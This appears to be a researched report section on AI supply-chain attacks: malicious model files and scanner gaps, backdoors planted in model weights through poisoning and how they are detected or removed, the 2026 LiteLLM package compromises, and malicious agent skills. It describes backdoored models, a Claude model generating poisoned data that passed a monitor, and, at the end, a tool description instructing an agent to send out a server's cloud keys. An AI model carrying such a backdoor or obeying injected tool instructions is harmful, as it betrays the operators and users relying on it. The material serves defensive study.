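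By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. But Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, found an identical copy of one timdedid file still available that day on Ollama, another site that distributes models. That copy had 173 downloads. Disabling a repository also doesn't remove the copies that people have already downloaded.

### Weights-only formats

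Safetensors is a file format that stores only weights. Each file starts with a list of the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers. Since the file has no instructions for rebuilding objects, it cannot make the loader run a function of the attacker's choice. The loader also rejects any file in which the listed blocks do not exactly fill the space after the list, which rules out the Mir2k hiding place.

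These protections apply to one file, but a model usually comes with several. Safetensors models keep their chat templates in a separate text file, where an attacker can poison them just as easily, and custom Python code is also separate. A rule that allowed only safetensors weights would not have stopped the ARTEX agent's second model, which had no weights.

The weights themselves can also carry malware. EvilModel, a 2021 study mentioned by Düzgün, hid malware in the digits of the weights that matter least to the model's answers. Safetensors does not prevent this, although another program would have to extract and run the malware. No file format can show whether a model learned harmful behaviour in training.

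Ali and Case list GGUF alongside safetensors as a weights-only format. The label is accurate in that GGUF files contain no pickle instructions, but an operator who took it literally might overlook the template and the extra bytes.

Old formats also persist when developers build on existing models. Nguyen and colleagues found that only four of the 24 models fine-tuned from the popular sentiment classifier had moved to safetensors.

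### How scanners work and what they miss

Most scanners look for dangerous code without running the model. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, reads the instructions in a pickle file, finds the functions they name and compares them with a list of forbidden ones. This is quick and safe, but the scanner can only catch functions that are on the list.

In *PickleBall*, Kellas, Christou and colleagues (2025) used test files to show how a malicious model can get past a scanner. One test file used an alternative to Python's usual file-writing functions to write to a file the attacker chose. The scanner ModelScan did not flag it because the alternative was not on its list of dangerous functions. Lengthening the list helps only partly, because many functions are harmless in one model and harmful in another, depending on what they act on.

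A scanner also has to open everything that a loader can open. ReversingLabs discovered malicious models in damaged pickle files that PickleScan could not scan properly. Python follows a pickle file's instructions in order, so any that come before the damaged part still run. Nested archives can cause similar problems. File size is another limit. Cornelißen notes that Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files under 2 GB, and language model weights are often larger.

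PickleBall instead allows only the functions that a particular kind of model needs, which it works out from the source code of the library that made the model. According to Ali and Case, it blocked the malicious files in its tests but failed to load 20% of the harmless ones.

Ali and Case built ModelShield, a scanner that checks a model by running it. It loads the file in a separate process, gives the model an artificial input if it needs one, and records every request to the operating system, such as a request to open a file or connect to a server. It then filters out the thousands of requests made by the surrounding software and compares the model's requests with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour. Half of the models took 12.3 seconds or less to scan.

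They used it on 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs between 25 March and 5 May 2026 and found 41 malicious ones, all among the 105,000 from Hugging Face. They then ran four existing scanners on the same 41. ModelScan detected 29%, PickleScan 56%, Fickling 80% and ModelAudit 93%.

The comparison probably favours ModelShield, because the test includes only the 41 models that ModelShield caught and omits any that only another scanner would have found. Ali and Case acknowledge that ModelShield cannot detect code that does not run during the analysis. It would presumably also miss a template that only changes the model's answers, since this involves no unusual request to the operating system. An operator would do better to use both kinds of scanner than to replace one with the other.

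False alarms matter too, because developers who see many of them will start to ignore warnings. An earlier study that Ali and Case cite also monitored models as they loaded, but 84% of the models it flagged were harmless. Even collections of known malware contain mistakes. *DITTO* (2026), which presents another scanner, removed a model from the malicious examples that PickleBall had used, after inspection and a run in isolation showed that the model did nothing harmful.

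The "harmless" labels in such tests are also uncertain. *ShadowPickle* (2026) treated models as harmless if they had many likes on Hugging Face and the hub's scanners had not flagged them. A popular malicious model that those scanners missed would have counted as harmless.

### Flagged models in public code

A warning on a model hub is useful only if developers act on it. Nguyen and colleagues searched GitHub for the names of the 16,977 models that the security company Protect AI had flagged by January 2026. The names of 3,757 of them (22.1%) appeared in public code, in 21,313 places across 5,040 repositories.

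The flagged model with the most references was a tiny one that Hugging Face made for testing software, which is a reason to treat these totals with caution. A model's name appearing in code also does not prove that anyone has loaded the model, much less that an attacker has exploited it.

Nguyen and colleagues analysed 1,156 Python files, excluding test code. They traced how each program passed the model's name to the function that downloaded or loaded the model, and grouped the recurring patterns. None of the patterns included a check of the model's provenance, such as comparing the file's hash with a known value. When programs did check something before loading, it was a practical matter, such as whether the file was already on the computer.

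They then examined 554 places where a program loaded a flagged model by a method relevant to the flagged problem. In 553 of them, the program used no safeguard against that problem, including 48 where "trust remote code" was turned on.

This figure overstates the danger for people with up-to-date software. Nguyen and colleagues count a program as unprotected if it calls PyTorch's loading function without explicitly requesting the weights-only mode. Newer versions use that mode by default, so the same code can be dangerous on an old installation but safe on a new one. Even so, the developers had not ensured that their programs would use the mode on older versions.

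### Why the counts differ

One search of Hugging Face found five malicious models among more than three million repositories, while another, which had a different target, flagged 16,977 models.

| Search | What it counted | Number found | Models or repositories searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Düzgün, 26 November 2026 | GGUF models with poisoned templates, some with hidden malware | 5 | 3,273,389 |
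| Ali and Case, March to May 2026 | Models that did something harmful to the computer when run | 41 | 105,000 on Hugging Face |
| Protect AI's database, as used by Nguyen and colleagues | Models with a file or structure that its scanners consider unsafe | 16,977 | About 1.4 million by April 2025 |

Düzgün's figure covers only confirmed attacks of one kind that were online on one day. It leaves out malicious models that Hugging Face had already removed, such as the fake privacy tool in May and the ARTEX agent's models two days before the scan. According to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026), only 226,310 of the repositories contained GGUF files. The other three million are included in the total but could not have contained this kind of malicious file.

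The Next Web (2026) reports that Protect AI found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, three times as many models as Nguyen and colleagues studied. Protect AI's figure counts warnings that built up over time, including false alarms and non-malicious models in a risky format. The total also depends on how serious a problem must be to count.

Dividing either number by the size of the hub would not show how common malicious models are. Düzgün's figures work out to one in about 650,000 repositories, whereas Ali and Case found one in about 2,600 uploads. This large difference mostly reflects what each search could detect and whether the hub had already removed the worst files. Ali and Case describe only two of their 41 as real-world malware, so the rest may include harmless demonstrations by security researchers.

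To estimate the true rate, researchers would need to check a random sample of uploads, including ones the hub later deleted, for all of these attacks. Operators still could not infer from that rate how likely they are to download a malicious model, because some models get far more downloads than others. If even a twentieth of the fake privacy tool's reported downloads were genuine, that single repository reached more computers than all five Malspark models combined.

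## Can a model's weights hide harmful behaviour, and would a buyer notice?

A model can be unsafe to use even if its file is safe to load. Suppose the museum downloads its small language model as a safetensors file, with a clean chat template and no custom code. A malware scanner will find nothing wrong, but the weights may still contain a backdoor that makes the model misbehave only when a particular signal, called the trigger, appears in the input.

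### How a model learns a backdoor

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built an early example, a model that recognised American road signs but read a stop sign as a speed limit sign if it had a sticker on it, such as a yellow Post-it note. They did this mainly by data poisoning, planting material in the training data to change what the model learns. Some of the training photographs showed a sign with a sticker and carried the wrong label. Training fitted the weights to these labels as well as the correct ones, so the model learned to read ordinary signs and to misread signs with stickers.

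The model's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by less than 1%. A buyer who tested it on their own photographs would probably have accepted it, because none of them would have shown the sticker that triggered the harmful behaviour.

Gu and colleagues explain the backdoor with two imaginary networks that process the same picture. One classifies the sign, while the other only detects the sticker and overrides the first network's output if the sticker is present. An attacker usually can't add a second network because the buyer has specified the architecture, but can train one set of weights to do both jobs.

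The attacker may be the supplier, who controls the whole training process and can set weights by hand, or an outsider who slips documents into the data that an honest supplier collects. An outsider has much less control, but can publish on the public web, where suppliers gather a lot of their text.

### How much poisoned data an attacker needs

Researchers used to describe poisoning attacks by the percentage of training data the attacker controlled. By that measure, large models seemed fairly safe, because even 0.1% of their training data is an enormous amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on that percentage.

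Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. The documents trained the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack worked at every size with 250 documents but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but they were no harder to poison. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

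The attack's success in fine-tuning also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success. They saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's API.

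An attacker could probably publish 250 documents easily. Carlini and colleagues (2023) estimated that an attacker might manipulate up to 6.5% of the text that developers take from Wikipedia. Whether 250 documents would be enough for a commercial model is less clear. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and more complicated ones may need more examples. The experiments by Souly and colleagues also stopped before the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, so they do not demonstrate a complete attack.

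Suppliers can screen their training data, but screening can miss harmful data. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that a Claude model could write training data that passed a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses and still made a small research model misaligned. Claude needed many attempts and could practise against the monitor, an advantage an outside attacker might not have.

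Checking a dataset by training a model on it can also miss a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned data with little or no effect by itself can create a backdoor once a developer adds clean data of a similar kind. In one experiment, the poisoned data was meant to make a model answer in German when a trigger was present. A model trained on 5,000 poisoned examples alone never did so. With 100,000 clean examples added, it answered in German 72% of the time when the trigger was present and never without it.

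Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean examples provide a contrast. If every example contains the trigger, nothing in the data links the behaviour to the trigger rather than to the task. The effect was smaller for harmful behaviour, where the rate of misaligned answers rose from about 7% to 16%. Even so, a supplier could test a suspicious dataset by itself, see nothing wrong, and then create the backdoor by mixing it with good data.

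### Why ordinary tests miss a trigger

Let *p* be the fraction of test prompts that contain the trigger. A single prompt lacks it with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent prompts all lack it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If one prompt in 100,000 contains the trigger and the museum tries 10,000 prompts, the probability that none of them will contain it is 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%.

The museum would need to test about 300,000 prompts for a 95% chance of meeting the trigger at least once. The rule of thumb is 3/*p*, where *p* is the chance that a prompt contains the trigger (here, 1 in 100,000). If visitors ask the assistant 1,000 questions a day and use the trigger as often as the test prompts do, a visitor will set off the backdoor about every 100 days.

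A reviewer may also miss the backdoor even when a prompt contains the trigger, since a wrong closing time looks like an ordinary mistake. If the trigger causes the bad behaviour only half the time, and a reviewer recognises it half the time, the museum needs four times as many prompts.

An attacker who wants to control when the backdoor works will choose a trigger that nobody types by accident. Then *p* is zero, and the probability of missing the trigger is 100% however many prompts the museum tries. Trying every possible trigger would also take too long. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) used the trigger "Quartz ledger:", which the model reads as four tokens (pieces of text) from a vocabulary of 49,152. There are nearly six billion billion sequences of four tokens, and a computer testing a million per second would need about 185,000 years to try them all.

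Some backdoors are easier to find because they respond to more inputs than the attacker planned. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger could also produce harmful responses. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that responded to phrases for Joe Biden, and found that the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated it, in up to 97% of cases. Unplanned triggers like these increase *p*. However, the fine-tuned models of Souly and colleagues rarely responded to phrases that merely resembled the trigger.

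### What cryptography proves

For some models, no practical inspection can reveal a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this for certain classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories) in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for deciding on loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the decision on any application by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the loan amount.

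One of their constructions works for any classifier, provided the bank can only submit applications and read the decisions. The company adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. If one part of the application is a valid signature for the rest, the check sets the decision instead of the classifier. Assuming that one-way functions exist (calculations that are easy to do but infeasible to reverse), the proof shows that nobody without the key can find even one application on which the altered model and the original disagree. A bank with the weights might spot the signature check, because the construction does not hide it.

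Goldwasser and colleagues also give constructions that stay hidden from a bank with the weights and all the training data. These apply only to two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer, a single layer of calculations between the input and the final weighted sum. One kind computes

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) ),

where x is the input, gᵢ and bᵢ are random numbers that define a cosine wave, and wᵢ is the trained weight on that wave. The company picks values of gᵢ that look random but share a secret: adding one particular pattern to any input shifts every wave by about half a cycle. Half a cycle turns a cosine into its negative, so every term in the sum changes sign, and the decision reverses.

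Telling these numbers from truly random ones is as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve those problems. The proof for the other kind of network, which uses a common building block called a ReLU, relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, which means finding a faint pattern in only a few of many measurements.

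The company needs to tamper only with the random numbers. It can run the agreed training program on the agreed data. An auditor who repeated every step from the same random numbers, as Donaghy and colleagues propose for OPEN-1B, would get matching results. To rule out the backdoor, the bank would have to supply the random numbers or verify how the company drew them.

None of this shows that today's language models contain undetectable backdoors, or that a supplier could hide one from a buyer with the weights. The random numbers in the proof stay fixed, whereas training normally changes all of a language model's many layers. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept.

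*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended the theory to networks with many layers. The altered weights are statistically so close to honestly trained ones that even a buyer with unlimited computing power could not reliably tell them apart. But the construction requires that the first layer be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, that the other layers not stretch or shrink differences too much, and that the inputs be whole numbers from a limited range. The key lets its holder make very different inputs produce almost the same output, which is a much more limited ability than making a chatbot follow secret orders.

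Bogdanov and colleagues also point out a weakness in the 2022 lattice construction. Someone without the key can find small changes that fool the model at least as well as the key holder's, so the key gives little extra power. They mention a 2024 method that does cover language models, but it relies on scrambling programs so thoroughly that nobody can read them, which is far too inefficient for practical use.

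These proofs also assume that the attacker constructs the weights. An outsider who poisons data has to rely on ordinary training to teach the model the trigger. Kaneko, whom Khilar cites, argues that a trigger too well hidden for anyone to recover would be too hard for the model to learn from poisoned data. If that is right, the proofs give more reason to worry about dishonest suppliers than about poisoned web pages.

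### Methods for finding backdoors

In 2019 IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, announced TrojAI, a programme on hidden backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches to detecting them that came out of the programme. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast, but works best on small models when the tester has clean models for comparison. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour to find an input that sets off the backdoor. It needs much more computing power but was arguably more successful, especially as the models grew.

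Microsoft released a scanner for language models in February 2026 and announced it in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale*. According to The Hacker News (2026), the scanner gets a model to reproduce material it memorised in training and picks out phrases that might trigger harmful behaviour. It then scores these phrases by their effect on the model's outputs and on its attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of a text the model draws on. The tester does not need to know the trigger or the harmful behaviour in advance.

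Hughes and colleagues studied the case of a buyer who has the weights and knows what behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean copy of the model. They built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. Their most successful method was a simple look-up that tries around 24,000 tokens one by one and ranks them by how often each produces the bad behaviour.

Khilar's method reads the trigger from the weights without running the suspect model. It measures how strongly fine-tuning changed the weights that respond to each token. Many of those changes happen in any fine-tuning, so the method compares them with the changes in about five clean models fine-tuned from the same base. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top candidate was "ledger".

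| Method | Access needed | Backdoors found | False alarms | Against an attacker who knows the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | The weights | 36 of 41 models | 0 of 13 clean models | May miss triggers trained to ignore near misses |
| Token look-up, Hughes and colleagues | The ability to run the model, and a known behaviour to look for | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases | On one model, 97% of random tokens had the same effect | Cannot find a trigger that is a topic rather than a word |
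| Weight comparison, Khilar | The weights, the base model and several clean fine-tuned versions | 14 of 14 models | 0 of 6 clean models | 0 of 16 and 0 of 2 models, for two kinds of attacker |

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports the scanner's results, which come from tests on models with at most 14 billion weights. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of clearing all 13.

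The scanner also looks for a fixed trigger phrase, which some backdoors do not have. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tested a released scanner, apparently Microsoft's, on 18 models that misbehaved whenever they received a certain kind of task rather than a fixed phrase. The scanner made the models misbehave but found no trigger.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) questions whether models reveal their triggers so readily. Of 512 random outputs from a model with a backdoor about Harry Potter, only one was related to the backdoor. This test did not use the full scanner, which extracts text more thoroughly. The trigger was also an obsessive way of talking rather than a set phrase, so the result applies mainly to backdoors of that type.

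The look-up's score overstates how well it would work for a buyer, because Hughes and colleagues had put the planted trigger on the list of candidates, and a buyer could not be sure that their own list included it. On some models, the planted trigger ranked 23rd or 345th, behind ordinary tokens that worked well as jailbreaks (inputs that make a model ignore its safety training). A second measurement, of how each token affects the link between the weights and the behaviour, removed most of these false positives. Three search methods more sophisticated than the look-up found only jailbreaks and never the planted trigger.

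Hughes and colleagues noticed that some backdoored models scored up to 10% higher or lower on a test of truthfulness than matching clean models. This difference would be a warning sign that is easy to check for, but the buyer they consider has no clean model to compare with.

Khilar's method has the best detection rate in the table but fails completely against a prepared attacker. One kind of attacker made the trigger unrecoverable, and the backdoor still worked every time. Avoiding detection can weaken the backdoor or the model, though. When Hughes and colleagues trained backdoored models to match clean ones on ordinary inputs, backdoors that changed a model's tone usually survived in the smaller models. Backdoors meant to stop a model from refusing harmful requests mostly failed, and the 8-billion-weight model lost about half its general ability.

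An operator who hosts the model can also monitor it for harmful behaviour during use. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity and predict whether it is about to behave harmfully. On models that researchers had backdoored, the probes ranked a harmful case above a harmless one more than 99% of the time. They might work less well on models trained to evade probes.

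The museum could use only the look-up on its hosted translation model, because the supplier keeps the weights. The look-up would take about 3.6 million requests, with about 150 test prompts for each of 24,000 candidates.

### Whether further training removes a backdoor

Many buyers fine-tune a model before using it, but this does not always remove hidden behaviour. Gu and colleagues retrained their American road-sign model to recognise Swedish signs, and the new model still did 25% worse on average when the sticker was present.

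In language models, clean training seems to weaken backdoors without reliably removing them. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in a 6.9-billion-weight model and then continued training it on clean text. The backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. They call earlier findings on whether backdoors persist inconclusive. Zhang and colleagues (2024) reported that backdoors that make a model produce gibberish survived training as an assistant in models of up to 7 billion weights. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, but they had planted them after the initial training.

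Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can rewrite a neural network so that gradient descent, the standard training method, has no effect on it. A backdoor in such a network would survive any amount of fine-tuning, but a buyer who fine-tuned the model would presumably notice that it learned nothing new.

Another approach is pruning, which deletes parts of the network to try to remove the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues found that deleting half of the attention components reduced the success rate of one group of backdoors from about 21% to 10%. The models kept roughly three quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. For backdoors that made the model's tone negative, pruning damaged the model about as much as it weakened the backdoor. With 90% of the network deleted, the models scored no better than chance on the knowledge test, but the trigger produced negative answers more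 often than before.

A more promising technique, targeted latent adversarial training, trains a model to behave well while its internal activity is being disturbed. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that it improved backdoor removal in the models tested, even when the defender did not know the trigger. Reese and colleagues nevertheless describe complete removal as unsolved, because a defender cannot be certain that nothing remains. A buyer who finds a backdoor would usually do better to replace the model than to repair it.

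Goldwasser and colleagues propose a way to weaken backdoors without finding them. The operator runs the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and averages the answers. This cancels the effect of triggers that are small compared with the noise. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can use a larger trigger, and too much noise makes the answers to ordinary inputs worse.

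### Backdoors outside the laboratory

Most evidence about backdoors in weights comes from models that researchers poisoned themselves. These experiments show what is possible and how well a detector works on known triggers, but not how often attackers use the technique. Attackers also have easier options, such as editing a model's chat template, which requires no training. The malicious models that Malspark found in November 2026 were made this way.

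A buyer needs to know how common backdoors are to judge how seriously to take a scanner's warning. Suppose one model in 10,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 88% of them but also flags 5% of clean models. In a million models, it would correctly flag 88 and wrongly flag about 50,000, so about one warning in 570 would be genuine. If one model in ten had a backdoor, about two warnings in three would be genuine.

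Backdoors would be hard to confirm even if they were common. A backdoor with a secret trigger does nothing until somebody uses the trigger, and the result may look like an ordinary error. Reese and colleagues also describe "natural trojans", false shortcuts that a model learns by accident, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit these much like a planted trigger. An investigator who discovers that a certain phrase makes a model misbehave therefore still has to work out whether anyone planted the trigger.

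## How do attackers slip malicious libraries and agent tools into AI systems?

Malicious libraries and agent tools are easier for attackers to use than backdoors in a model's weights, which take skill to plant and may stay idle for years. A library can act as soon as a program runs it, and a tool can act as soon as a model reads its description. The attacker only has to get the component into the system, either by tricking someone into choosing a malicious one or by tampering with one that operators already use.

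### Misleading names

A developer usually installs a library by typing its name, and the package manager downloads whatever package has that name on a public site, which for Python is the Python Package Index (PyPI). In typosquatting, an attacker registers a near copy of a popular package's name, such as one with a hyphen left out, and waits for people to mistype or misread the name. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), most malware on the site arrives in new packages that either have look-alike names or rely on the attacker persuading people to install them. Developers create 700 to 800 new projects there every day, too many for the site's staff to inspect by hand.

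Other attackers take over a name that used to be genuine. A model's address on Hugging Face combines an account name and a model name. If the owner deletes the account, someone else may be able to re-register its name and put a different model at the old address. Programs that still use that address will download the new model. In 2025, researchers at Unit 42, part of Palo Alto Networks, re-registered abandoned names that Google's and Microsoft's model catalogues still listed. When they deployed those models, their own code ran on the cloud computers.

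Attackers can also get names for malicious packages from coding models, which sometimes write code that calls for packages that don't exist. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen and colleagues (2025) generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models and found that about a fifth of the recommended packages were invented. They then reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. In 43% of cases the same name came back every time, so an attacker can predict which names are worth registering.

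Those models are now old, and newer ones probably invent fewer package names. But coding agents often install packages themselves, so there may be nobody to notice an odd name before the code runs.

### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

Attackers who take over a popular package can reach even users who install it under its correct name. They usually get in through a maintainer's account or the build pipeline, the automated system that tests a project's code and publishes its releases. Attackers have used both against LiteLLM, a gateway library like the one in the museum's assistant. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* describes LiteLLM as a single interface to more than 100 model APIs, so a computer that runs it may hold keys to several suppliers' models.

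The March attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a free scanner from Aqua Security that checks software for known flaws. On 19 March, a criminal group called TeamPCP used one of Aqua's automated accounts to publish a malicious version of Trivy, according to Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*. JFrog found that LiteLLM's pipeline, which ran Trivy as a safety check, always installed the newest version.

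In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), name two other causes. Every step of the pipeline ran in the same environment, and that environment contained permanent keys for publishing releases. The scanner did not need those keys, but its poisoned version could read them.

On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers used the stolen keys to upload an altered version of LiteLLM, 1.82.7, directly to PyPI. The public source code contained no malicious code. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later, according to Trend Micro. The malicious code in the first version ran when somebody started the LiteLLM gateway. The second version added a file that Python runs every time it starts, so any Python program on the computer would set off the malware.

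LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the malware looked for cloud keys, database passwords and the keys developers use to log in to other machines. It sent them to a web address that looked like LiteLLM's but belonged to somebody else. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, also lists cryptocurrency wallets among the targets.

The attack came to light only because of a bug in the malware. *LiteLLM PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) explains that the company FutureSearch was using an agent plug-in inside Cursor, a code editor, and the plug-in installed LiteLLM as a transitive dependency. The bug made the malware start copies of itself until the computer ran out of memory. Proulx (2026), in Boost Security's report, adds that the attackers used a stolen maintainer account to silence the disclosure and exposed 70 of the company's private code repositories within minutes.

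### How many people the March release reached

The sources disagree about how long the two versions were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes. CryptoSlate's *Hackers sneak crypto wallet-stealing code into a popular AI tool* gives 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI reports more than 119,000 downloads in 2 hours and 32 minutes. It took 1 hour and 19 minutes for somebody to report the malware, and most of the remaining time for PyPI to block it. PyPI can see its own logs, so its figures are probably the best available, but it does not explain why the others are so much lower.

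Download counts can also overstate the number of victims. An automated pipeline may install the same package hundreds of times a day, and some downloads come from researchers and mirror sites.

PyPI estimated that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installs don't pin a version and so take the newest release. It based this on the library's normal rate of around 1,700 installs a minute and the roughly 780 a minute that fetched a malicious version during the attack. Many of the people installing LiteLLM may not know they use it, because it comes with other packages. CryptoSlate reports that 2,337 packages on PyPI depend on LiteLLM, and that 88% of them accepted the malicious versions.

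People who used LiteLLM's official container image, which bundles the program with everything it needs, were safe because the image pinned its packages to specific versions.

In August the security company CloudSEK estimated that the attack had affected 2,500 organisations and more than 430,000 build pipelines. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) lists Nvidia, AWS, Samsung and Salesforce among those potentially affected, and reports CloudSEK's warning that the numbers are a reconstruction of who was exposed and need independent checking. The pipeline figure is more than three times the number of downloads PyPI recorded, so it can hardly be a count of infected pipelines unless most of them got the package from a copy stored elsewhere.

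### The LiteLLM compromise of October 2026

LiteLLM rebuilt its pipeline after March, separating the steps and replacing its permanent PyPI keys with temporary ones. In October, an attacker got in using a key that LiteLLM had accidentally published in May and never revoked.

Jensen and Wang (2026) give the maintainers' account in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*. On 27 May, somebody at the company included the master key to an experimental agent platform in a public file. Staff quickly noticed, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but the master key stayed valid. On 10 October, an attacker used it to enter the platform and found a GitHub token, a string that gives a program access to an account. Agents needed the token only to propose code changes, but it belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and carried all of the owner's rights.

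With that access, the attacker ran code in LiteLLM's internal repositories and stole the tokens of two engineers. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) has the timeline for 21 October, in UTC:

- **10:08 to 11:08:** The attacker overrides the protections on the release pipeline and makes it take its code from "Berri-AI", a look-alike of the company's real account, "BerriAI".
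- **11:39:** The pipeline publishes version 1.107.0 to PyPI, and container images follow at 11:46.
- **11:53:** The attacker deletes the records of the pipeline's run.
- **12:06:** Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reports the attack.
- **13:23:** PyPI blocks the release.
- **14:20:** LiteLLM finishes removing or replacing the container images.

A release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to get bug fixes out faster, allowing any two engineers to start and approve a release. The attacker started a release with one engineer's token and approved it with another's. Jensen and Wang point out that the stricter rule might not have helped, because somebody with the owner's token could have switched it off. But that would have left more traces, which the attacker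 seems to have wanted to avoid.

LiteLLM's staff learned of the malicious release shortly before 13:00, almost an hour after Machluf's report. Removing the container images took longer than blocking the PyPI release, partly because the people with access to them were asleep.

The October malware also ran every time Python started. Endor Labs' *LiteLLM 1.107.0 Compromised* reports that the malware took the model suppliers' keys that LiteLLM itself stores. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes how it could load more code from a remote server.

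*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud keys to see which AI models they could reach. Criminals who do this run models on the victim's account at the victim's expense. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach. Australian police have charged two men over their alleged membership of TeamPCP, the group behind the March attack, but nobody has publicly identified the October attacker.

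| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | A poisoned scanner in the build pipeline | A master key published in May and never cancelled |
| What the attacker stole from LiteLLM | Permanent publishing keys | GitHub tokens of the owner and two engineers |
| How the release reached PyPI | Direct upload, bypassing the pipeline | Through LiteLLM's own pipeline |
| Time on PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes (PyPI) or about 40 minutes (LiteLLM) | 1 hour 44 minutes |
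| Downloads | More than 119,000 | About 49,000 |
| Official container image | Safe | Compromised |

The October release was harder to recognise as malicious. In March, a careful user could have compared the package with the public source code, or noticed that it had not come through the usual pipeline. In October, the real pipeline built and signed the malicious release, so users could not tell from the valid signature whether the code was safe.

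### Agent skills

Developers share agent skills on public registries much as they share code. In August 2026 the security company Zenity Labs reported a campaign on skills.sh, a registry run by Vercel. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes how attackers copied existing skills and published the copies under similar names. The copies were harmless at first, but once they had plenty of downloads, the attackers added instructions for agents to collect passwords and cloud keys and send them out.

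One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs, though some presumably date from when the skills were still clean. Zenity could not say how many people those installs represent or how many agents had followed the instructions. The researchers also found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills, and hundreds of empty names that somebody had reserved, apparently for later use. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity identified, but users still have to delete the copies on their computers.

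*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 31,132 skills from two marketplaces, using a scanner that combines fixed rules with a language model's judgment. The scanner flagged 26.1% of them for at least one vulnerability, such as sending data to outside addresses or asking for more access than the task needed. Skills that came with scripts were about twice as likely to be flagged as skills with only written instructions.

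More worryingly, 5.2% of the skills had serious patterns that suggested malicious intent. But Liu and colleagues inferred that intent from the skills' contents, and a legitimate backup skill may also need to read private files and send them elsewhere. When they checked the scanner's warnings, about 13% were wrong.

### Why a tool's description can steer an agent

The agent program tells the model what each tool does by copying the tool's name and description into the model's input, along with the operator's instructions and the user's question. The model cannot reliably distinguish a description from an instruction because both are text.

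Suppose the developer of the museum's calendar tool adds a sentence to its description telling the model to read the server's settings file before looking up opening hours and to include the file's contents in the request. If the assistant can read files and the model follows the instruction, an ordinary question about Sunday hours sends the museum's cloud keys to the developer. The tool's code only receives and answers requests, so it might contain nothing suspicious, and a malware scanner that checked only the code would miss the attack.

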